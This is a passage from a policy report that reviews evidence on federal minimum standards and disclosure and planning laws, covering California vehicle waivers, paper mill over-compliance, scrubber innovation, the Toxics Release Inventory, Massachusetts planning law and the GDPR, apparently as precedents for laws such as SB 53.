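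In the main simulation, extra gasoline use elsewhere offset about 80 percent of the gasoline saved by new cars in the adopting states in the first year. The share stayed above 70 percent through 2020. Most of the extra use came from carmakers selling larger and less efficient new cars in the other states. Some came from used cars, because higher prices for new cars led households to keep their old ones longer.

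The simulation included a benefit that supporters of state rules often cite, that strict limits encourage inventions that improve cars everywhere. It assumed that about 40 percent of fuel economy improvements would come from new technology that could spread. Raising that share to 75 percent barely reduced leakage, because better technology also makes the federal average easier to meet, which lets carmakers sell even more large cars in states without the Pavley limits. Leakage dropped sharply only when the share exceeded 90 percent, far above what engineering studies suggested.

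The state limits also cost more than a tighter federal standard that saved the same amount of gasoline, at $7.77 per gallon saved compared with $4.52.

These results depend on the federal standard constraining carmakers. Other economists had estimated that complying with it cost carmakers much less than the simulation assumed. Goulder and colleagues therefore also simulated a standard that barely constrained carmakers in the first year. Leakage over the whole period was still 68.9 percent, compared with 70.1 percent in the main case, because the federal standard was due to tighten.

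Leakage fell to about 53 percent under stricter Pavley limits, which started at 30 miles per gallon and rose to 50. It fell because carmakers might not use their full allowance when the state rule is stricter. In the example above, if they don't want to sell cars dirtier than 32 units, they won't use the full allowance of 34.3. The national average then falls to 28.4, and leakage is 47 percent.

Whether leakage matters also depends on the pollutant. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a car emits it, so a cut in California achieves nothing if emissions rise by the same amount in Texas. Smog is mostly a regional problem, so cleaner cars in Los Angeles help people there even if cars elsewhere get dirtier. In later work with Robert Stavins, Goulder found that leakage usually doesn't occur unless federal policy lets manufacturers average across states. The federal rules in force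 alongside California's early exhaust limits applied to individual cars, so those limits could cause little leakage of this kind.

The study simulates a policy that the 2009 agreement replaced before it was carried out in full. It also assumes that state rules don't affect federal law, although California's rules had their largest effects by changing federal law. Goulder and colleagues acknowledge the argument that state rules may be worthwhile because they bring federal legislation sooner, and say the national agreement largely eliminated leakage between states. Their evidence is much stronger against state rules that stay in place for years under an unchanged federal average than against a state rule that leads to a national one.

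### The waivers since 2025

In 2025 Congress found a faster way to override California. The Congressional Review Act lets the Senate vote to repeal recent federal rules by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most legislation needs. The agency then can't reissue substantially the same rule unless Congress passes a new law. For decades the EPA had treated California's waivers as orders, which the Act doesn't cover. In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three of them as rules and sent them to Congress, although the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office both judged that waivers didn't qualify.

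Congress voted to repeal three of California's emissions waivers, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025. One waiver had let California require that a rising share of new cars sold be zero-emission, reaching 100% in 2035. The other two covered heavy trucks. California and other states sued. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025) quotes the EPA's reply: "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law."

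On June 12, 2026, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, some of which had been in force for years, including the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse gas standards and the waiver for its rules on small engines, such as those in lawn mowers. In July the agency added two more, for ships in port and harbour craft. California sued again, and on September 2 Howell issued a preliminary injunction. She ordered the EPA to withdraw the reclassifications of the four June waivers as rules "and other such reclassifications", and barred it from giving them effect. She reasoned that if the agency called a waiver a rule to get it before Congress, it had to follow the procedures that apply to rules.

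The administration appealed. On November 4 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the injunction (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The injunction does not restore the three waivers that Congress repealed in 2025. Carlson warns in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* that California's suit over those three may be harder to win, because judges are more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency decision.

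In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Fuel economy standards remain in law, but Congress cut the penalty for missing them to zero in July 2025. If Congress also repealed the waivers for California's greenhouse gas standards, no American government would directly limit these emissions from new cars, and the ban on separate state standards would probably still apply.

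These changes weaken Goulder and colleagues' case against state standards. When carmakers had to meet a federal average, selling cleaner cars in states with stricter rules let them sell dirtier cars elsewhere. They no longer have to meet one, so a state greenhouse gas rule would lose much less of its effect to leakage today than in 2009. However, the states' power to impose such a rule is now at its least secure.

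### Whether carmakers fell back

Long before these repeals, the federal fuel economy minimum for passenger cars stopped rising and stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon from 1990 to 2010. Goulder and colleagues note that average fuel economy was roughly constant over the decade before their study, although the technology kept improving. Carmakers mostly used the improvements to make cars heavier and more powerful. Some companies exceeded the standard, but the industry as a whole didn't use better engines to reduce fuel use when the law didn't require it and too few buyers wanted it.

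The events of 2025 are a more direct test because legal pressure fell suddenly. The industry's main trade association had lobbied for repeal of California's zero-emission rule. In October 2025 General Motors announced a $1.6 billion charge for cutting back its electric car plans, citing the end of federal tax incentives for buyers and weaker emissions regulation. In December Ford said it would take about $19.5 billion in charges, mostly related to electric vehicles, and stop making the fully electric version of its F-150 pickup. It blamed low demand and high costs as well as regulatory changes.

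In 2019, Ford was one of the four companies that promised California they would do more than federal law required. Its retreat fits the prediction that leading companies do less once legal pressure falls. But the $7,500 federal tax credit for electric car buyers also ended on September 30, 2025, which would have cut electric car sales under any emission rule. The companies cite both causes, and their investment plans can't show how much each contributed. Oil companies had a simpler reason to want repeal. The trade groups that joined the EPA's side in the 2026 case represented refiners and oil producers, and they told the court that California's standards would reduce their members' sales.

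### Answers to the four questions

Federal limits forced every carmaker to sell much cleaner cars, including in states that would never have passed a strict law. Limits based on a company's average still allowed some dirtier models. Under the federal limits that began in 2004, once fully in force, a company's cars could average 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, but a single model could emit up to 0.20. A few foreign manufacturers chose to pay fines rather than meet the fuel economy standards, though they had only a small share of the market.

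Carmakers exceeded federal requirements when stricter state law was a real prospect, as in 1998 and 2019, or when buyers or credits rewarded them for it. Little in this history suggests that federal minimums made leading companies do worse. The flat period in fuel economy suggests that a minimum does little to improve the industry if nobody raises it.

Limits on smog-forming pollutants tightened for about four decades. California scheduled its fleet average for smog-forming gases to fall every year until 2010, while the federal average for nitrogen oxides stayed at one level once fully in force. The National Research Council noted that California could revise its standards quickly, whereas the EPA had historically waited for Congress to direct or authorise new ones. Greenhouse gas standards have been much less stable. Federal limits were introduced after the 2009 agreement, weakened in 2020,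 tightened again under the next administration and removed in 2026.

Other states adopted California's car standards because Congress allowed it, and that right gave them leverage over carmakers. Congress has withheld the same right for small gasoline engines. Under a 2003 law, California may still set standards for these engines, but no other state may adopt them. The law also required the EPA to write new national standards for the engines, so other states depend on the federal government for any improvement.

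## Factory and power plant pollution under federal minimum standards

Congress gave the states more freedom over factories and power plants than over cars. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 set federal minimums, and any state may impose stricter limits without a waiver. Plants have reported their pollution to regulators for decades, so researchers can check whether companies cut pollution by more than the limits require, whether control technology keeps improving, and how many states set stricter limits.

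### Limits based on what technology can achieve

*Success and Backlash* (Andreen, 2013) recounts that states had the main responsibility for water pollution before 1972. One argument for national minimums was that they would prevent a race to the bottom. A 1977 House of Representatives report warned that companies planning new plants would play states off against each other.

Both Acts rely on technology-based standards. Regulators base each limit on how much pollution the best equipment in practical use can remove, but they usually let the plant choose its equipment. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory may discharge waste into a river only with a permit that limits its pollutants. State agencies issue and enforce most of these permits under federal supervision.

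Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA decides how much of each common pollutant the outdoor air may contain, and every state writes a plan for meeting those targets. The EPA also limits emissions from new plants nationwide. Its 1971 rule let a new coal-fired power plant emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from its fuel. Some plants could meet that limit just by burning low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress demanded a percentage cut instead, partly to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal. The resulting 1979 rule made most new plants remove 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, or 70 percent if their emissions were already very low. In practice, these plants needed a scrubber, a device that uses a substance such as limestone to capture the gas.

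Since 1977, large new plants have also had to show that they will use the "best available control technology". At first, states could weigh a technology's benefits against its cost and its effect on local jobs. In 1987 the EPA told applicants to start with the most effective technology available and reject it only if it was technically or economically infeasible. This minimum rises as technology improves, without any new law. But the first company to prove that a better device works may then have to install it in its own next plant, which is the ratchet effect that Weitzman described.

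### How far below the limit paper mills operate

American paper mills typically discharge much less than their permits allow. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2007) studied monthly reports from 251 large mills in 28 states, covering 1990 to 1996 and 1998 to 2004. They looked at suspended solids and biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), a measure of organic matter that uses up the oxygen in water as it decays. On average, mills discharged 38 percent of their BOD limit and 31 percent of their limit for solids. In nine out of ten monthly reports, BOD was no more than about 75 percent of the limit. The mills measured their own discharges, but employees who falsify a report can go to prison, and an EPA review found the data accurate.

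States rarely fined mills. Shimshack and Ward counted 39 relevant fines in 14 years, with a median of $9,000. Yet after a state fined one mill, BOD discharges from the other mills in that state fell by about 6 percent over the next year, and solids by about 8 percent. Even mills already far below their limits cut their discharges. In a simple economic model, only violators would respond to a fine, and they would cut their discharges only to the legal limit. When Shimshack and Ward reassigned the fines to mills at random, the effect disappeared, so a nationwide trend is unlikely to explain it.

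However, fines can't account for most of the over-compliance. A response of 6 to 8 percent is small compared with the gap of more than 60 percent between the average discharge and the limit, which Shimshack and Ward don't try to explain. Fifteen of the 28 states issued no fines, and their mills broke the limits less often than mills elsewhere. The limits may have been loose, although earlier research by McClelland and Horowitz rejected the idea that further cuts cost the mills almost nothing.

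### Why mills do more than the law requires

Mills discharge less than their limits allow partly to leave a safety margin. They clean their wastewater with microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and other conditions, so discharges vary from month to month. About half of all BOD violations came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the limit.

Suppose a mill's monthly discharges follow a bell curve around its target, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the limit. If the mill aims at the limit, it will break the law in half the months. If it aims at 60 percent of the limit, it will break the law in about 2.3 percent of months, or once every three to four years. Lowering the target to 55 percent roughly halves the remaining risk, which may be worthwhile if the state has just started fining violators. Some real mills occasionally have months far worse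 than this curve predicts, so they need a larger margin.

The same equipment removes both BOD and solids, so a mill that guards against a BOD violation also discharges fewer solids. Shimshack and Ward found that the risk of accidental BOD violations helped explain how discharges of both pollutants responded to fines.

A company measures this kind of margin from the legal limit, so it might not perform as well without a limit. Under SB 53, developers write their own commitments, so a company could get the same margin by promising less.

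Mills also invest because they expect the rules to tighten. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, visited 14 pulp mills in Washington State, Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand. They interviewed managers and, for most mills, regulators. The nine American and Canadian mills whose permits they could compare with discharges released, on average, 38 percent of the biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) and 36 percent of the solids their permits allowed, close to the American averages. Mills had often made their major investments in response to pending or anticipated rules. Treatment plants are expensive and last for years, so a company that builds one only for today's limit may soon have to rebuild it.

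The third reason is pressure from neighbours and campaigners. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), an earlier paper from the same project, describes a mill that spent $13 million on odour controls no law required. Complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. Location can matter a great deal, even for two mills in Washington state under the same laws and regulators. One stands on a city waterfront in view of commuters, and its manager met environmental groups two or three times a month. The other is the main employer in a small, remote town. The remote mill discharged almost four times as much BOD, even after Kagan and colleagues adjusted for its second, dirtier process.

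Neighbours don't guarantee good behaviour, though. The city mill's previous owner was notorious for ignoring the local environment. Kagan and colleagues sorted the mills by management style, from "reluctant compliers" to "true believers", before they analysed the pollution data. Management style had a correlation of 0.76 with BOD performance, whereas a mill's country or state made no consistent difference. With so few mills, they couldn't separate the effect of management from that of money or local pressure. Companies that were more profitable in the early 1990s also had cleaner mills later in the decade.

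These causes often act together. After Greenpeace activists hung a banner on one company's headquarters, BOD discharges from its Georgia mill fell by a third between late 1990 and early 1994. They then fell by almost half in the two years from October 1994, around the time the mill received a new permit. Gunningham and colleagues attribute the later cuts partly to the expectation of tighter rules. In British Columbia, similar campaigns led to a 1991 law that ordered mills to stop discharging chlorinated organic compounds by the end of 2002. The law followed the discovery of dioxins, a group of toxic chlorine compounds, in shellfish near pulp mills. The dirtiest mill's discharge of chlorinated organic compounds fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998.

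### Whether a minimum freezes technology

Scrubbers provide better evidence than paper mills that companies do no more than a minimum standard requires. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) compared 180 scrubbers at American coal-fired power plants. The table groups them by the federal rule that applied and by the share of sulphur dioxide they could remove.

| Federal rule | Below 90% | Exactly 90% | Above 90% |
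|---|---|---|---|
| None (construction began before August 1971) | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 1971 rule | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| 1979 rule | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| 1990 law (in service from 1990) | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 41 scrubbers under the 1979 rule, 18 removed exactly 90 percent of sulfur dioxide and only seven removed more. Most of those below 90 percent qualified for the easier 70 percent requirement. A third of the scrubbers at plants that predated the federal rules exceeded 90 percent, so the technology did not limit removal to 90 percent.

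The 1990 law dropped the 90 percent requirement and introduced emissions trading. From 1995 the dirtiest power plants needed an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and they could sell any they didn't use. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber. Raising the scrubber's removal rate from 90 to 95 percent would cut emissions from 10,000 tons to 5,000. Under the 1979 rule, the plant would have earned nothing for that improvement. Under the 1990 law, it could sell the 5,000 allowances it no longer needed. Allowance prices soon fell to roughly $100, and at that price the sale would bring in $500,000 a year.

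To test whether inventors had responded to these incentives, Popp estimated how the stock of patents available when a plant installed its scrubber affected the scrubber's pollution removal rate and running costs. Patents from before 1990 had almost no effect on removal, even when he allowed the inventions 17 years to reach their greatest influence, so slow adoption doesn't explain the result. They did cut running costs, with an average patent saving each plant about $4,000 a year, or about $6 million across the industry over 30 years. That is roughly four times the research spending behind a typical American patent. Patents from after 1990 cut costs and also improved removal, with each year's inventions raising the removal rate of new scrubbers by about 1.6 percentage points.

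On this evidence, the mandate changed the purpose of invention without stopping it. The contrast with the 1990s is probably less sharp than it looks in the table, because plants no longer had to install a scrubber. Popp cites an estimate that 55 percent of the emission cuts in 1995 came from switching fuels, mainly to low-sulphur coal. The plants that still chose scrubbers were probably those where removing a lot of sulphur was most profitable.

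Without regulation, there might have been little scrubber technology to freeze. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found no more than four American patents a year for controlling sulphur dioxide before 1970, and at least 76 a year afterwards. The number of American scrubber suppliers grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Invention peaked in 1988, when inventors expected Congress to tighten the law, though the bill failed. Major laws and this failed bill explained 39 percent of the year-to-year variation in patents, compared with 4 percent for government research spending. The comparison somewhat favours regulation, because Taylor and colleagues chose which years to count as responses to a law. But the jump after 1970 is hard to explain without regulation, because earlier public research money had produced few patents.

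In a companion paper, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2004) reported that new scrubbers became notably more efficient and cheaper to build as more plants used them. Engineers may have learned from running scrubbers as well as from patented inventions, which would explain the apparent conflict with Popp's result. Emissions trading didn't increase invention. Popp found that patenting peaked before trading began, and Legal Planet (2012) describes a later study in which Margaret Taylor concluded that American emissions trading had not stimulated innovation and might have slowed it. Allowances were worth less than analysts had expected.

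Trading also removes the minimum for each individual plant. The legal scholar David Driesen, as summarised by Taylor and colleagues, points out that trading gives plants that sell allowances a reason to do more than their share and buyers an equal reason to do less. Goulder and colleagues found a similar problem with fleet averages for cars. Total pollution still falls if the overall cap is strict, and by 2000 the cap was about half of 1980 emissions.

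Early mandates can also discourage later upgrades, as the history of paper mills suggests. The United States required its mills to install a second stage of wastewater treatment in the 1970s, but British Columbia didn't require this of its coastal mills until the 1990s. By 1998 those Canadian mills had newer equipment and discharged less on average than the American mills. The American mills had already complied, so they had less reason to replace equipment that still worked.

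### States that forbid their own agencies to go further

States are free to exceed the federal minimum, but many have chosen not to. McElfish (1995) reported in *Minimal Stringency* that nearly half the states, mostly in the South and the intermountain West, had barred their environmental agencies from writing rules stricter than the federal ones. Some of these bans covered a single subject, such as wastewater limits in Iowa and hazardous waste in New Mexico and West Virginia.

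More recent counts concern water. The Environmental Law Institute's *State Constraints* (2013), a survey of all 50 states, found that more than two-thirds had laws that could stop agencies from protecting waters more broadly than federal law does. These included property-rights laws as well as bans on stricter rules. The institute's 2022 update identified 27 states with limits on filling gaps in federal protection. The two surveys may not have counted the same kinds of law, so the lower figure doesn't show that states had repealed any.

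These laws turn a federal floor into a ceiling for the state agency. If Congress or a federal court weakens the federal rule, the agency may be unable to restore the lost protection. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the Clean Water Act's protection of wetlands to those with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. North Carolina's legislature restricted its own protection to wetlands that federal law covers, so many wetlands lost both federal and state protection. But Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect wetlands that the ruling had left out.

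A state ceiling is easier to remove than a federal one, because the state's legislature can repeal it or pass a stricter law. It also leaves other states free to act. In a 2001 survey of state clean air programmes, a substantial number of states exceeded federal standards. States strengthened their programmes in response to citizens' demands, and the survey found no sign that economic pressure was leading them to weaken their rules.

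These counts don't show whether the federal minimum made states less ambitious. The minimum gives a legislature a convenient level at which to stop. But a state that bars its agency from exceeding the federal rule might have written an even weaker rule without a federal one, and McElfish sees the bans as a sign of how little many states would do without strong federal regulation.

### The four questions for industrial pollution

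The worst paper mills improved a great deal. In British Columbia, BOD discharges per ton of pulp fell by 91 percent between 1990 and 1999, and the gap between the cleanest and dirtiest mills narrowed. The worst power plants avoided strict national limits for much longer, because Congress worried about the cost of adding equipment to old plants and applied the limits only to new or substantially modified ones. That made new plants more expensive, so utilities relied on their old ones. About 260 of the dirtiest generating units faced no national limit until 1995, when one set by the 1990 law took effect. A minimum that exempts existing companies or products can therefore help keep the worst of them in business.

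Customer demand often limits how much further the best mills improve. One Canadian mill invested about $1 billion in new facilities and began making pulp without chlorine. Too few customers wanted the paper, which was cream-coloured and more expensive, so the mill went back to using some chlorine. Managers elsewhere considered it a failed experiment. Kagan and colleagues concluded that regulation had produced the industry's largest cuts in pollution, partly because each company could expect its competitors to pay for the same equipment.

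The written standards became stricter in steps, usually after Congress acted. The 1970 Act required the EPA to review its limits for new plants every four years, but between 1971 and 1990 the agency changed the sulphur dioxide limit for large new power plants only once, after Congress ordered it to. Only the requirements under the "best available" test could become stricter between those steps.

Companies with mills in several jurisdictions told Kagan and colleagues that when one jurisdiction tightened its rules, others commonly followed. Germany required scrubbers on its power plants soon after the United States did, and American suppliers sold equipment there when demand at home was weaker than they had expected.

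## Toxic-release reporting and pollution-prevention planning laws

Permit limits cover only some of the chemicals that American factories release. In the late 1980s, Congress made plants publish how much they released, and some states made them write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals. Neither kind of law required plants to cut pollution to a set level, which makes these laws the closest precedents for laws such as SB 53.

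### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster, Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which plants report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land. At first, the requirement covered manufacturers that made or used more than a threshold amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The Act doesn't require plants to reduce their releases.

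Reported releases fell by 45 percent between 1988 and 1995, according to Fung and O'Rourke (2000). E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013* reports a 21 percent decline from 2013 to 2022, when releases from 21,752 facilities totaled 3.3 billion pounds. This later decline is harder to interpret because EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes most of it to metal mines, which disposed of less waste on land.

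Publication could change a company's behaviour. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) recounts that some managers were shocked to learn that their company was at or near the top of the list of polluters. Those companies began setting goals and monitoring their releases.

Investors also reacted when the EPA published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995) found in *Pollution as News* that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the companies whose share prices fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors may have been expecting lawsuits or stricter rules, so part of this pressure could have come from the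 prospect of future law.

Fung and O'Rourke give most of the credit to citizens and campaign groups, who could use the figures to single out the worst polluters. Neighbours also seem to have learned something from the data. When new industries had to join the inventory in 1998, the economist Nicholas Sanders found that house prices in affected areas fell by 2 to 3 percent after the industries' figures came out. Earlier research had found no such response from households.

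### How much of the fall was real

Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before the inventory, so there is no earlier trend to compare with the fall in reported releases after 1988. Companies also calculate their own figures, often from estimates. If a plant's first estimate was too high and a later one was more careful, the inventory shows a reduction even if actual releases stayed the same.

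The reporting threshold can make a small improvement look large. Suppose plants must report their releases of a chemical only if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. A plant uses 10,100 pounds and releases 5,000 of them, then cuts its use to 9,900 pounds. Its actual releases fall by about 100 pounds, but its reported releases fall from 5,000 pounds to zero.

A plant can also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one that may be just as harmful. The inventory has no figures for unlisted chemicals, so it can't show how often this happened. There is some evidence that plants moved waste around. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) cites a study by Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova in which the inventory had no effect on total releases but changed the split between on-site releases and waste sent elsewhere. Other studies it reviews found strong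 effects.

Some of the real cuts probably had other causes. Chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act make up about half of the inventory by weight, and in 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to set technology standards for major sources of toxic air pollution. In 1991 the agency invited more than 5,000 companies to halve their releases of 17 priority chemicals by 1995. Companies met the target a year early, but the Clean Air Act listed all 17 as hazardous air pollutants, which gave many plants a legal reason to cut them anyway.

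Publication therefore probably accounts for only part of the 45 percent. Konar and Cohen's result is better evidence that publication had some effect, because companies in the same industry faced broadly similar rules. Their result still depends on self-reported data.

### Laws that require a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulations by the stage of a company's work they control. A technology rule specifies equipment or procedures, a performance rule limits a result, such as pounds of waste discharged, and a planning law controls how the company studies and manages its risks. Technology rules suit industries whose plants are alike and change slowly, while performance rules suit harms that regulators can measure cheaply. Planning laws are for problems where regulators can rely on neither type of rule, such as chemical accidents, which are rare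 and have different causes at different plants.

The effect of a planning law depends on whether planning is already profitable for the company. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company that sees a 10 percent chance that studying its processes will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company on average, so the company will do it without any law if it costs less than that, but not if it costs $150,000. A law that only requires planning can help in the second case, because about one such company in ten will find the saving and then make the change in its own interest.

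But a planning requirement won't lead a company to make a change that benefits only its neighbours. Coglianese and Lazer set out four possibilities:

| Does planning pay the company? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

They think the last case is probably the most common. However, forcing companies to carry out their plans can discourage them from looking for expensive safety measures. Suppose the study also has a 10 percent chance of revealing a measure that the regulator would then make the company pay $2 million for. The study's average value drops from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, before subtracting the cost of the study itself. A company that would have done the study voluntarily now has a reason not to, and one that is legally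 required to do it has a reason to leave expensive findings out of its plan. Regulators therefore need to be able to judge whether a plan is honest and complete, as well as whether the company followed it.

### The Massachusetts law of 1989

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace how these chemicals move through their plants, evaluate ways to use less, and send the state a report on their planning. A planner authorised by the state must certify each company's plan, but the plans are confidential and companies don't have to carry them out. SB 53 is stricter because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

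In the early 1980s, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade, an environmental group, MassPIRG, looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to prevent this, and the legislature unanimously passed the much weaker planning law that resulted.

In one survey, about 80 percent of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state credits the law with at least part of a 41 percent fall in companies' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and of an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions. Emissions fell more than the national average, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states also beat the average without a comparable law.

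### Comparing states with and without planning laws

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides a better test. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and Bennear used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants in those states with changes elsewhere. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all plants equally, such as the national publication of their toxic-release figures.

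Plants under planning laws cut their total releases by more than other plants did. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, an earlier conference report by Coglianese and Nash, puts the difference in Bennear's research at nearly 60,000 pounds per plant. Plants under these laws were also more likely to adopt "source reduction", changing a process so that it creates less waste. The main doubt is whether the laws caused all of the difference, because a state where campaigners are strong enough to win a planning law may also be one where plants face more local pressure to clean up.

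Bui and Kapon found an effect in the same direction, with state pollution-prevention programmes cutting the average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 percent. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and counted only chemicals that plants had to report throughout, so additions to the list couldn't distort the result. The programmes were broader than planning laws and included technical advice, grants, awards and penalties for failing to report. Technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional regulation didn't already cover, which suggests that such programmes are most useful where no numerical limit or technology standard exists.

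### Why the effect might fade

A planning law works mainly by making companies find changes that save money, and a plant can make each of these only once. If a first plan identifies ten possible changes and three would save money, the company makes those three. Its next plan starts with the seven that cost more than they save. Unless prices or technology change, the second plan may lead to no further changes, in which case releases stop falling, without necessarily rising again.

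Plants in other states may catch up. Bui and Kapon found that the benefits of state programmes spread to plants elsewhere, mainly through industry networks rather than between neighbouring states. A comparison between states could therefore show a shrinking effect even if every improvement lasted, and it would understate what the programmes achieved nationally.

Larger improvements usually need a different kind of incentive. Many participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise thought the most significant improvements depended on large capital investments or a markedly different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead to either. Some expected the benefits of planning to grow over time, because new information takes a while to reach the engineers who design the next product or production line. Companies in the EPA's voluntary programme for the 17 priority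 chemicals adopted more source reduction than other companies, but the difference seemed to shrink in later years, which is some evidence that benefits can fade.

### What gave these laws their force

Publication put pressure on companies partly because the inventory made them easy to compare. Every plant reports in pounds, so a journalist can rank plants without understanding how they work. Pounds are a crude measure, since a pound of a mild chemical counts as much as a pound of a very dangerous one. But written plans would be harder to rank, and in Massachusetts the public couldn't read them, though it could still follow their results in the inventory.

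Someone also has to be able to use the information. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more press coverage of their emissions. A plant with few newspapers nearby may report the same emissions without anyone noticing.

Judging a plan takes more expertise than reading a ranking, as American food regulators discovered. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify points where contamination could occur and write plans to control it. The department had inspectors in every plant, but most lacked the training to evaluate a plan's design. When it examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and at 42 of them the company's hazard analysis was incomplete. Officials at the two largest inspection offices thought they might need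 five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

Even so, *Salmonella* became about 10 to 60 percent less common in the meat the department tested, depending on the product. The department had combined the planning requirement with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so the limits may have caused part of the decline. Regulators can combine planning with limits only where they can measure at least part of the harm.

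The threat of stricter law also led Massachusetts companies to negotiate. Its influence is consistent with the finding by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett that toxic releases fell more where conservation groups were gaining members. Programmes backed by less legal pressure achieved less. The EPA's Strategic Goals Program encouraged metal-finishing companies to improve their management and do better than the law required. About 300 joined, but many of their improvements came before the programme started in 1998, and Jason Scott Johnston concluded that its own effect was limited at best. An EPA effort to clean up the Charles River in Boston had better results, which Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson attributed in large part to the accompanying inspections and enforcement.

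### The four questions for disclosure and planning laws

The worst polluters had the most to lose from publication, because journalists and campaigners look at the top of a list first. Konar and Cohen's result suggests that companies responded when investors punished them. Plants below the reporting thresholds escape publication. Planning laws put less pressure on a company that doesn't want to improve, because it can write an acceptable plan and ignore it, or promise little if the law requires it to follow the plan.

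These studies provide no evidence that leading companies relaxed their efforts, but most report averages, which reveal little about the cleanest plants. Neither kind of law sets a numerical limit at which a company can stop cutting pollution. Still, a plant with some of the lowest releases in the inventory may gain little by cutting further, and a planning law offers no reward for an improvement that costs more than it saves.

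The reporting duty has grown from about 300 chemicals to 827, and power plants and government facilities now report as well. Congress had let the EPA add or remove chemicals and change which facilities must report, so the duty could grow without a new law each time. It still requires only reporting and does not limit releases.

Federal reporting didn't stop states from going further. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) notes that 34 states had adopted broader disclosure laws for toxic emissions by 2003. Far fewer states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Congress did require planning nationwide for the narrower danger of accidents. Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, more than 15,000 facilities that handle hazardous chemicals must write and carry out prevention plans.

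## European data protection law and companies outside Europe

A wastewater limit affects only the plants it covers, but a website can serve the whole world from one set of code. If companies ever follow a strict rule everywhere because one version is cheaper than two, they should do so online. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018, is a well-studied test of this idea.

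The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis for using this data, such as the person's consent, and may collect only what its purpose requires. People can see the data a company holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, object to its use, and move it to another service. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a website stores non-essential cookies, small files that let a site or an advertiser recognise a device.

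The GDPR applies to any company, wherever it is based, that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. According to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), maximum fines used to range from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country. The GDPR raised the maximum to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It doesn't apply when a company outside the EU serves a customer outside the EU, so those are the cases to examine for evidence that companies spread its standards by choice.

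According to Schwartz's *Global Data Privacy* (2019), the conventional wisdom was that the EU had become "the world's privacy cop" through its market power. This view assumed that companies couldn't separate Europeans' data from everyone else's, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

### Microsoft and Facebook in 2018

Microsoft behaved as the theory predicted. In May 2018 it announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights, including the rights to see, correct and delete personal data, to its consumer customers worldwide.

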